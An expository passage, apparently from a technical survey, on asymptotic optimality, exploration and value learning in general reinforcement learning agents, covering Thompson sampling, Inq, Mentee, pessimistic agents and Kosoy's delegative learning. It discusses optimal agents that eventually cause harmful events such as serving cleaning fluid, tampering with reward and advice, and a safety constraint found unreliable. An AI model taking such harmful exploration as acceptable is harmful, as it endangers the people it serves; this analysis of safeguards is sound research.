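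In one environment, pressing "up" earns 0.5 and pressing "down" earns nothing. A run of "down" is long if it covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight. At the start of a long run the agent's value is at most 0.375, when it could be 0.5, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making long runs after some step T. A second environment is the same except that, after step T, completing a long run makes "down" earn 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it acts the same way and never completes a long run after T. It gets at most 0.5 in the second environment, where it could have got at least 0.75.

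This argument need not apply to an agent that chooses at random. Such an agent's value is an average over its own future choices, so it loses very little if it is very unlikely to explore soon. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will still explore infinitely often.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because for any such policy, some environment computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The optimal agents described below are therefore incomputable in the full class, although some become computable in smaller classes.

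With the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. An agent this patient can find it worth searching for a better reward even if the search takes as long as the agent has already been running. Suppose "up" earns 0.5, "down" earns 0.25, and only pressing "down" from some step t to step 2t would reveal a better reward. By the end of such a run, the agent has spent half of its steps on it. If it makes infinitely many such runs, its average shortfall exceeds 1/64 infinitely often. If it eventually stops, there is an environment in which the next run would have unlocked a reward of 1 per step, and the agent's shortfall there stays at 1/8 or more.

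### Bursts of exploration

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, where the horizon doesn't grow. The agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of about ln n random actions. In its first million steps, it explores in about 14 bursts, for a total of roughly a hundred steps.

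The proof starts from the fact that the agent's model eventually stops changing. The agent moves down a list of environments, permanently discarding each one that its percepts contradict. Percepts never contradict the true environment, so the agent can't move past it. Let ν be the final model, and suppose that the best policy for ν falls short of the truly best policy by some fixed amount on average. The shortfall is then substantial at a positive fraction of all steps. A burst starts at step n with probability 1/n, and the sum of these probabilities over those steps is infinite, so infinitely many bursts start there.

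For any tolerance, some fixed number of steps h covers all but that share of the remaining weight, and the bursts eventually last longer than h. With two actions, each long burst has at least a 2^(−h−1) chance of following the truly best policy for that long. There are infinitely many bursts, so this eventually happens. The percepts must then contradict ν, because the better policy would have scored higher under a model that predicted the results of both policies correctly. But ν was the final model, so the supposed shortfall can't exist. The bursts take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's time, so they don't affect the average.

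The bursts must stay at least as long as the horizon as it grows. Lattimore and Hutter expect the proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of t. Lattimore's doctoral thesis describes another agent, BayesExp, which explores in phases chosen to maximise its expected information gain. It is weakly optimal in random environments too, provided the horizon grows more slowly than t.

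### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson suggested choosing between treatments at random, giving each the probability that it is the best one. Leike and colleagues apply this idea to general environments. Their agent draws one environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that covers all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. It then draws again, and ε shrinks towards 0 over time. They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment μ, whatever the discount weights are.

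The proof starts from the fact that each environment's posterior probability converges and that of μ doesn't approach 0. From some time on, a finite set of environments therefore holds nearly all of the probability, and each of them keeps a probability of at least some q > 0.

Next, consider how far the agent's hypotheses disagree about the future that its own policy will produce. For each environment ρ, let D(ρ, ξ) be the total variation distance between ρ's forecast of that whole future and the mixture's. The posterior average of these distances is

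F = Σ wₕ(ρ) · D(ρ, ξ), summed over environments.

If ρ were the true environment, D(ρ, ξ) would approach 0 by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Averaging over all ρ with their prior weights, the mixture's expectation of F therefore approaches 0. The true expectation is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so it approaches 0 too. Late in the agent's life, a newly sampled environment ρ is thus very likely to agree with μ about the results of the agent's own policy.

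This would be of little use if the agent always did the same thing, but its own policy includes the best policy of every environment in the finite set. It has a chance of at least q² of drawing the same environment twice in a row, which covers any window of one effective horizon. If the forecasts of ρ and μ for one of these best policies differed by x, their forecasts for the agent's own policy would have to differ by at least q²x. For example, if q = 0.1 and the forecasts for the agent's policy differ by at most 0.0001, then x is at most 0.01. So ρ and μ assign nearly the same value to each of these policies. Let η be the largest difference, including the share ε that lies beyond the window. Then

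best value in μ ≤ value of μ's best policy in ρ + η

≤ value of ρ's best policy in ρ + η

≤ value of ρ's best policy in μ + 2η.

The policy the agent has drawn therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2η. The probability that all of this holds approaches 1, and η can be arbitrarily small, so the expected shortfall approaches 0.

Leike explains the result informally by describing how wrong environments lose weight. If the agent draws an environment that overstates its prospects, it earns less than expected, which counts against that environment. An environment that understates the agent's prospects loses weight when the agent draws a good environment and earns more than expected.

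Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In a counterexample, the agent earns 0.5 per step by staying where it is, but a path two steps away may open at some unknown time and lead to something better. However long the path has been closed, it may open later, so the agent never stops drawing environments in which it is open. When it does, it commits to both steps. After the first step it would be better to turn back, which at a discount factor of 0.9 has a value of 0.45, compared with at most 0.405 for going on. With probability 1 the agent makes this mistake infinitely often, though at ever rarer times. (Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes it as such.)

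### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first agent known to be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. They call it the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or *Inq*. Most of the time, Inq maximises expected reward under its mixture. It also considers *expeditions*, which are plans for the next m steps, and for each m it finds the expedition with the largest expected information gain, G. At every step it takes the next action of that expedition with probability

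p = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), ηG },

where η is now a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. It does the same for expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, and the caps are chosen so that all these probabilities add up to at most 1.

Inq never commits to an expedition. To complete a two-step expedition, it must decide to explore twice, each time with a probability of at most 1/12. This avoids the mistake that Thompson sampling makes on the path. An agent that committed to long expeditions would start one infinitely often, and its value would drop each time.

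The central step of the proof is that there is only a finite amount to learn. The information the agent expects to gain over its whole life is at most the entropy of its prior, −Σ w(ν) ln w(ν), which is finite if the prior falls off slightly faster than AIXI's. If Inq explores with probability p, it completes an m-step expedition with probability pᵐ, so it expects to gain at least pᵐG, which is at least pᵐ⁺¹/η. The expected sum of pᵐ⁺¹ over all times is therefore at most

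m · η · (entropy of the prior) / w(μ).

The bound includes the factor m because expeditions that begin at different times overlap, and w(μ) because it has to hold in the true environment, not just on average under the mixture. Since the sum is finite, p approaches 0 with probability 1. For a fixed m the cap is constant, so p can approach 0 only if G does. The agent can then learn almost nothing more from even the most informative m-step expedition. Since the true environment keeps some probability, the mixture's forecasts must become accurate for every m-step policy, including those that Inq almost never follows.

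If the agent has a bounded horizon, accurate forecasts over a fixed window give accurate value estimates, so Inq can compare all policies correctly. Its total probability of exploring also approaches 0, so the gap between its value and the optimal policy's value does as well.

This last part of the proof fails when the horizon grows, because accurate forecasts over every fixed window no longer guarantee accurate values. Cohen, Catt and Hutter "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in this class.

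They also tested a simplified Inq in small grid worlds, where a dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered its cell. Averaged over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp on a 10 by 10 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the latter moves at random instead of looking for new cells when it samples a world where the dispenser is too far away for its planner.

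### The pattern behind the proofs

The proofs differ in how they measure information. Lattimore and Hutter count the environments that the agent can still rule out before it reaches the true one, Leike and colleagues use the average disagreement F, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter use entropy. In each case the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, and it keeps exploring while any remains. If the shortfall persisted, the agent would have to be wrong about the value of some policy, and trying that policy would be informative. The agent would then try that policy, or one like it, infinitely often and gain more than the finite amount available, which is a contradiction.

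A single assumption connects values to information, namely that two hypotheses that disagree about the value of a policy also disagree about the percepts it will produce. With rewards, this holds automatically because the value of a policy is an expectation of discounted rewards, and the rewards are part of the percepts. For example, if two environments differ by 0.3 in the value of a policy, their forecasts under that policy differ by at least 0.3 in total variation distance.

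### Replacing environments by pairs

Let each hypothesis be a pair (ν, u) of an environment and a goal, and let (μ, u₀) be the true pair. None of the published theorems covers this case, so what follows is derived here by going through their proofs.

The proof steps about information still hold. The posterior probability of each pair is a martingale, and that of the true pair doesn't approach 0. The information gained about pairs equals the information gained about environments, because percepts never change the probability of a goal given an environment. Inq therefore explores as it would if it were learning only about environments, and its forecasts become accurate for every policy over any fixed number of steps.

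The step from values to information fails because the two readings of the tea drinker's mornings assign different values to serving tea, 1 and 0, but predict the same percepts whatever the agent does. Once Inq has learned how often the person picks tea, its expected information gain approaches 0 and it stops exploring. If it still gives a probability of 0.1 to reading B, on which the person prefers coffee, it will serve tea from then on, even if reading B is correct.

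Thompson sampling is easy to apply to pairs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues observe in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017) that it doesn't need an explicit reward, only a rule that assigns a best policy to each hypothesis. Each pair has a best policy because discounted goals meet Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition.

However, the proof no longer shows that the drawn policy is nearly best for the true goal. It compares the policy's value in ρ with its value in μ, and forecasts can bound the difference only if both values use the same goal. The sampler still comes to act nearly optimally for whichever goal it has drawn, provided the prior allows that goal to be paired with the true environment. Otherwise, it may never try the policy that would serve that goal best. Just before a draw, the sampler's expected shortfall under the true goal is therefore at most its probability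 of drawing a wrong goal, plus an error that vanishes.

In the tea example, that probability never vanishes. If the person prefers tea, a sampler that assigns reading B a probability of 0.1 keeps drawing the wrong goal one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each draw lasts 44 afternoons, so in about one period in ten the sampler serves 44 cups of unwanted coffee. Its shortfall just before each draw is 0.1, and it isn't optimal in any of the three senses. In the setting with rewards, the first unwanted coffee would have been evidence against reading B. Here the person drinks it without comment, as both readings predict, so the probability of reading B stays at 0.1.

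The table compares the sampler with agent X, which has the same beliefs but always serves the drink with the higher expected utility.

| Average utility per afternoon | If the person prefers tea | If the person prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| X, which maximises expected utility | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampler | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The sampler hedges, which lowers its expected utility from 0.9 to 0.82 by its own estimate. No method can do well under both readings, because every policy's shortfalls under the two add up to 1. No agent is therefore asymptotically optimal in a class that contains both pairs.

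### Evidence that only some agents collect

When evidence about the goal exists, whether an agent finds it depends on how the agent explores. Suppose again that the thank-you button is on the teapot and that agent Y starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person prefers tea. If Y maximises expected utility with a discount factor of 0.9, it serves coffee forever. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws tea as the goal after five periods on average and then serves it for 44 afternoons. If the person does prefer tea, one such period typically raises the odds on tea from 1:4 to about 9:1. The sampler keeps drawing both goals until the evidence settles which drink the person prefers.

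The same sampler fails if it can learn the person's preference only by asking. In the earlier example, suppose the agent could ask which drink the person prefers and get a truthful answer, at a penalty of 3. An agent that already knew the preference, whether for tea or coffee, would have no reason to ask, so asking is not part of the best policy for either goal. A Thompson sampler therefore never asks, and it continues to draw the less probable goal one time in five.

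Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe this weakness in a different setting. Thompson sampling rarely takes an action known to be inferior, even if the action is informative. They note that this problem doesn't arise in the most common theoretical models of reinforcement learning, which is why researchers studying those models had overlooked it. A value learner may face it often, because asking people what they want usually helps it learn the goal but not achieve it.

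With η = 1, Inq asks on the first morning with a probability of at least 1/2, because the answer would give 0.50 nats of information to an agent that assigns the two drinks probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It does this even though asking carries a penalty of 3 and it estimates that the answer is worth only 2 at a discount factor of 0.9.

### A value learner that does not explore deliberately

Sometimes a plain value learner needs no added exploration. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proved that if any policy at all achieves a vanishing shortfall in every environment of a class, and can do so starting from any history, then the Bayesian agent achieves it too. The proof also works for pairs, because it uses only the fact that the agent maximises a weighted average of values. Let π be the policy that does well everywhere.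 By maximising the average value, the value learner also minimises the average shortfall, so

wₕ(μ, u₀) · (learner's shortfall) ≤ Σ wₕ(ν, u) · (shortfall of π under (ν, u)), summed over pairs.

If π falls short by at most 0.001 under every pair and the true pair has probability 0.1, the learner falls short by at most 0.01. As the history grows, the right-hand side approaches 0, while the probability on the left-hand side stays above some positive number.

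Suppose Y uses the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)) and the button is on the teapot. From any step t, a policy could serve tea for √t afternoons, count the presses, and then serve whichever drink the count supports. As t grows, the test's share of the remaining weight and the chance of a wrong conclusion both approach 0. Some policy therefore does well under both goals, so Y itself becomes optimal without added exploration. The argument fails with geometric discounting because a test of any useful length always takes up a fixed share of the remaining weight.

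Hutter showed that such policies exist for Markov environments in which some policy keeps visiting every state, if the horizon grows without limit. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can achieve even weak optimality there with the same weights that make Y learn the person's preference. Patience helps if a short test can settle the question, but not if the necessary test can take half of the agent's life.

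### Assumptions that restore the proofs

The table lists the assumptions that the different results need. In each, the true hypothesis must have positive prior probability.

| Agent | Further assumptions | Optimality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Rewards in the percepts, computable environments without randomness, geometric discounting | Weak | Published |
| Thompson sampler | Rewards in the percepts | In mean | Published |
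| Inq | Rewards in the percepts, bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy | Strong | Published |
| Bayesian agent | Some policy does well under every hypothesis from every history | Strong | Published for rewards, extended to pairs here |
| Thompson sampler over pairs | Differences in value show up in forecasts | In mean | Derived here |
| Inq over pairs | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy, wrong goals stay testable | Strong | Derived here |

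The proof carries over to Thompson sampling over pairs if some constant C exists such that, after every history and for every policy, two pairs differ in value by at most C times the total variation distance between their forecasts. With rewards, C = 1. If the person can press the thank-you button after either drink, the two goals differ by at most 1 in value and their forecasts differ by at least 0.2, so C = 5 is large enough. The chain of inequalities then holds for pairs, with an error that is up to five times as large but still vanishes. If the button is less reliable, and the person presses it with probability 0.51 or 0.49, C must be 50. If the agent can only watch the mornings, no C is large enough, because the forecasts are identical.

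This assumption is sufficient but not necessary. In the example of the button on the teapot, the assumption fails because the forecasts agree as long as the agent serves coffee, but the Thompson sampler still learns the preference.

For Inq over pairs, suppose that each environment ν with a wrong goal stays *testable*. This means there is a number of steps m and a distance c > 0 such that, after every history, some m-step policy would make the forecasts of ν and μ differ by at least c. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected information gain of that policy is at least c² times the smaller of the two environments' probabilities. Inq's expected information gain approaches 0 while the probability of μ does not, so the probability of ν has to. (The combined probability of all wrong goals also approaches 0, because the hypotheses far down the list are very unlikely ever to gain much weight together.)

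Inq's forecasts are then accurate for every policy, and it has identified its goal. If each estimated value is off by at most e, the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the best one by at most 2e. The goal gap, the third term in the error bound for value learners, is at most the probability of wrong goals, so e approaches 0 and Inq is strongly optimal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses a different argument to show that small errors lead to a small shortfall, and this argument also holds for any fixed goal. If no single change of action would ever gain the agent more than 0.001, its total shortfall at a discount factor of 0.9 is at most 0.01. But a value learner can recognise such gains only if it has the right goal.

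Some agents can learn a preference even when it isn't testable. Suppose the button is on the teapot and the person gradually loses interest in it, so the probability of a press differs from 0.5 by only 0.1/√t. No fixed c works, because each test is weaker than the last, but an agent that always serves tea still learns the preference. A Thompson sampler learns it too, since it serves tea with a probability equal to its credence that the person prefers tea, and the evidence adds up without limit. Inq, however, explores less as the button becomes less informative. Its chance of exploring falls roughly as t^(−1/4) and the evidence from each exploratory cup falls as 1/t, so it can expect only a finite amount of evidence from exploring. If it starts out favouring coffee, it may serve coffee forever.

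## What does a guarantee about the limit say about a finite lifetime?

A guarantee about the limit is compatible with any behaviour over any finite stretch. An agent could act at random for its first trillion steps, forget everything it saw, and follow Inq's rule from then on. With geometric discounting, it would still be strongly asymptotically optimal, because what remains of a computable environment after those steps is itself a computable environment, and Inq's theorem applies from that point.

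In the class of all computable environments, there is no date after which the agent is guaranteed to be nearly optimal in every environment. Take two machines again. The left one pays 0.5 per step. The right one pays nothing before some step k and 1 per step from then on. For any k, compare this world with one in which the right machine never starts paying. The two look the same before step k, so the agent has the same plans in both. Let x be the expected value of 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps from step k until the agent tries the right machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's shortfall just before step k is at least 0.05x if the machine never starts and at least 0.5(1 − x) if it starts at k. For any x, at least one of these bounds is 0.045 or more, so for every date there is an environment in which the agent still falls short by that much. This is compatible with strong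 optimality, which only requires the shortfall to vanish eventually within each environment.

Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite bounds on performance in general environments, except on the error in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. The logarithmic bound on prediction errors limits how often an agent can misjudge the value of its own policy. Suppose an agent knows its goal, discounts at 0.99 and gives the true environment a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. For its value estimate to be off by more than 0.02, its predictions must diverge from the true environment by at least 0.0002 nats over the next 459 steps. The expected divergences over all such windows add up to at most 459 · 13.9 nats, so the expected number of steps at which the estimate is that far off is at most about 32 million. These steps may come arbitrarily late, and the bound doesn't cover policies that the agent never tries.

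### A run of bad evidence

In the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), Michael Cohen, one of Inq's designers, assumes that the hardest part of value learning has been solved, so the agent understands what counts as evidence about the utility function that people would endorse on reflection. The agent can learn almost any utility function, depending on what it observes, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits that produce this sequence. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole life is therefore less than 1.

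The argument doesn't change what happens in the limit. Over an endless life, the share of flipped bits approaches its tiny true rate, and Cohen expects a competent value learner to cope with that. He adds that he would willingly accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit, given that certainty is impossible.

Ordinary noise can mislead an agent in the same way, and in that case we can calculate the risk. Suppose agent Y serves tea to a person who prefers tea and presses the thank-you button after 60% of the cups. Once Y has seen n more signs for tea than against it, the probability that later signs ever erase this lead is (2/3)ⁿ. For a lead of 10, which takes Y about 50 afternoons on average to build, the probability is 0.017. For a lead of 50, which takes about 250 afternoons, it is less than two in a billion.

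A reader of the post similarly argues that an agent with more data would need more false data to change its mind. The calculation supports this, since most of the risk falls early in Y's life. The reader also objects that an event can be possible and still have probability 0, such as getting exactly 1 when picking a random number between 0 and 1. But the run here is finite and each flip has a positive probability, so the whole run does too, at least if the flips are independent. Some of the disagreement was only about wording, because "not safe with probability 1" can mean that the agent is certain to be unsafe or that it isn't certain to be safe. Cohen meant the latter.

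Another commenter objects to the title because the post shows only that nobody has yet proved a stronger result, and one may still hold. The commenter expects a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound to hold if the agent really understands the evidence. Such a bound guarantees that by time T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ shrinks as T grows.

Y has a guarantee of this kind if the person can press the button after either drink. After 500 afternoons, with probability above 0.999, Y is at least 99% sure of the person's true preference. We can calculate this because each afternoon's evidence has a known minimum strength. The commenter expects similar bounds for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For general environments, the commenter expects that asymptotic optimality is probably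 the best possible guarantee. The two-machine example supports this view.

### Why exploration ends badly

An agent can make a fatal mistake and still be asymptotically optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that this has serious consequences, assuming that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. They call this the *No Heaven* assumption.

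An event is *accessible* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow some computable policy for a fixed number of steps and cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem is that if an agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the situation recurs at a positive fraction of all steps. If the event is the agent's destruction, the strongly optimal agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, *incapacitated*. Losing the ability to destroy oneself usually means losing many other abilities too. For example, a psychiatric hospital may restrict access to pens to prevent self-harm, which also makes it harder for patients to write.

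To prove the theorem, suppose the agent tries some course of action only nine times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Consider a second environment that is identical until the tenth try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth try, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and its value stays below 1 in both. It could have had a value of 1 in the second environment, so it isn't strongly optimal there. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If each try has a 0.01 probability of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand tries is about 0.00004.

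The theorem covers every event, not only the agent's destruction. If an agent of this kind makes tea in a kitchen with cleaning fluid under the sink, it will sooner or later serve the cleaning fluid, unless somebody locks the fluid away. Having the right goal doesn't prevent this, because the same proof works with utility in place of reward, provided that after every history some computable stream of percepts would fully satisfy the goal.

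This theorem is also about the limit, so we can't learn from it how soon the disaster comes. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent starts about 14 bursts of exploration in its first million steps. If each burst carried a 1% risk of destruction, the agent would have an 87% chance of surviving those steps. Its chance of survival wouldn't drop below 1% until roughly step 10¹⁹⁹.

This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seem more defensible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

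### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called *Mentee*, which explores only by letting a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action. Its priors over environments and over the mentor's policies each give the truth a positive probability. Like Inq, it calculates how much it expects to learn, in this case from watching the mentor act for m steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward.

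If Mentee has a bounded horizon, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring approaches 0, as does any shortfall in its value relative to the mentor's. The proof again relies on the amount to learn being finite. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor's choices, it predicts their results accurately, so it can accurately estimate the value of the mentor's policy. It can do the same for its own policy, and it would follow the mentor's if that were better. If the mentor serves the right drink 80% of the time, Mentee's long-run value is therefore at least 0.8.

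In one experiment, Mentee ran on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

Mentee explores safely, but it may still enter a trap while pursuing reward because it wrongly believes there is none. Cohen and Hutter address this with a *pessimistic* agent, whose guarantee covers its whole life. This agent considers the smallest set of its most probable hypotheses whose combined posterior probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. It defers to a mentor if that seems likely to bring much more reward, or if every policy has a worst case of 0.

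Let E be an event that hasn't happened yet, such as the person drinking cleaning fluid. If E is simple enough to compute, the agent's class also contains a copy of the true environment μ that differs only in giving no reward after E. Until E happens, both predict the same percepts, so their odds never change. With β close enough to 1, the copy is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of 0, and the agent either does something else or defers. (Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same device to stop AIXI from ever doing anything useful.) This protection fails only if the posterior probability of μ collapses, and the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

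(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where c is the prior weight of the copy divided by that of μ. If w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, setting β = 0.9999999 keeps the risk below 1% for the agent's entire life.

Designers don't have to know how to describe E, which is a great advantage if they can't list everything that might go wrong. But the agent avoids harmless novelties in the same way. If nobody has ever served the person cocoa, the agent will probably let the mentor serve the first cup.

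### Delegation and regret

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) judges an agent by its *regret*, a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality. Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the agent's own policy, both measured from the first step. Here we divide it by the total discount weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. A fatal mistake counts towards regret for the rest of the agent's life.

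No agent can guarantee low regret without help. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other traps the agent in a state with reward 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, it loses at least about half of the attainable value in one of the two possible worlds.

Kosoy's agent may therefore delegate a step to an advisor. Two things must be true of the advisor in every state:

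- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε.

An advisor who meets these conditions may still be far from optimal. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses at random meets the conditions, so an agent that always delegated could have high regret.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite-state MDP and the advisor's policy, and it discards those whose probability falls too low. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe the agent as taking only actions that it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy explains that the agent can generalise from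 other states, because an observation in one state may rule out a hypothesis about all of them.

Kosoy takes the limit in the discount factor γ and not in time, because regret counts from the first step and running an agent for longer never removes what it has already incurred. If the agent that can ask which drink a person prefers, at a penalty of 3, asks on the first morning, its regret is 3(1 − γ), which is 0.3 for γ = 0.9 and 0.003 for γ = 0.999. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the penalty is compared with the discounted reward still to come. The limit therefore compares different agents, each more patient than the last, and for each of them the bound covers the whole discounted life. Designers have to choose γ in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

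Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis on the list is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). With high probability, the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, but the bound on regret falls only by a factor of ten, and the number of delegations rises by about the same factor.

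An explicit bound can still be too weak to be useful. The constant grows faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, it is at least 75 times a second constant, which the paper doesn't specify. If that second constant were 1, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require 1 − γ to be about 3 · 10⁻¹², or a planning horizon of roughly 300 billion steps. The agent's actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

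The conditions on the advisor are demanding too, since people make irreversible mistakes. Kosoy replies in the discussion that most actions that look reasonable don't have important irreversible consequences. She also suggests judging the advisor's actions by the advisor's own beliefs about the world. This would weaken the guarantee, but the advisor would still consider building the agent the best available strategy.

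She also suggests keeping the agent's policy statistically close to the advisor's, so that if the advisor loses long-run value slowly, the agent does too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related safeguard is unreliable if the agent stays close to a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy rather than to the policy itself. Such a prediction can give some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take.

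According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), delegation can also protect the agent's reward and advice from tampering under certain assumptions. Kosoy explains in the discussion that one of these is that the advisor's own actions never lead to corruption. Cohen's cosmic rays violate this assumption because they can strike no matter what anyone does.

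### Who knows the goal?

Mentee and Kosoy's agent both have direct access to the true goal. Mentee receives a reward in every percept, while Kosoy's agent is given the reward of every state at the start and has to learn only how the world and the advisor behave. A value learner is uncertain about its goal, so neither guarantee applies to it without modification.

Kosoy has also studied agents without this access. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows the reward function, and the agent has to infer it from the advisor's choices. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this case, but as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains, the proof needs a much stronger assumption, that the optimal action is the one the advisor is most likely to take.

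The tea drinker example shows why the weaker assumption isn't enough. Suppose the person acts as the advisor and picks tea on 80% of mornings. The advisor then picks the optimal drink with probability 0.8 if the person prefers tea and 0.2 if the person prefers coffee. For ε = 0.1, the advisor meets both of Kosoy's conditions in either case. An agent that sees no rewards therefore can't tell which drink is optimal, and its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, however close γ is to 1. The stronger assumption implies that tea is optimal, but the agent can't check that assumption by watching the person.

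An agent can also learn the reward through experiments. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an example in which learning is impossible even without traps. One action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the two states look identical and the agent doesn't know which action is which. She then requires the reward to be a fixed function of how the environment would respond to the agent's actions. Under this requirement, the agent can estimate the reward of any state through some experiment, though running it may mean giving up some reward.

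| Setting | How the agent learns the goal | What the proof assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | From a reward in every percept | The true environment and the mentor's policy have positive prior probability, and the horizon is bounded | At least the mentor's value in the limit |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | It knows the reward of every state | The advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) |
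| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | From the advisor's choices | The advisor's most likely action is optimal | Regret vanishes as γ approaches 1 |
| Imperceptible rewards | From experiments | No traps, and experiments have a bounded expected length | Regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor |

The last setting is the closest to a value learner that can ask people what they want. Differences in reward always show up in some experiment, and a patient enough agent can accept the short-term loss from running it. But the designers have to specify how the result of an experiment determines the reward. If they assume people always answer truthfully, but someone answers out of politeness, the agent will have low regret measured against the wrong goal.
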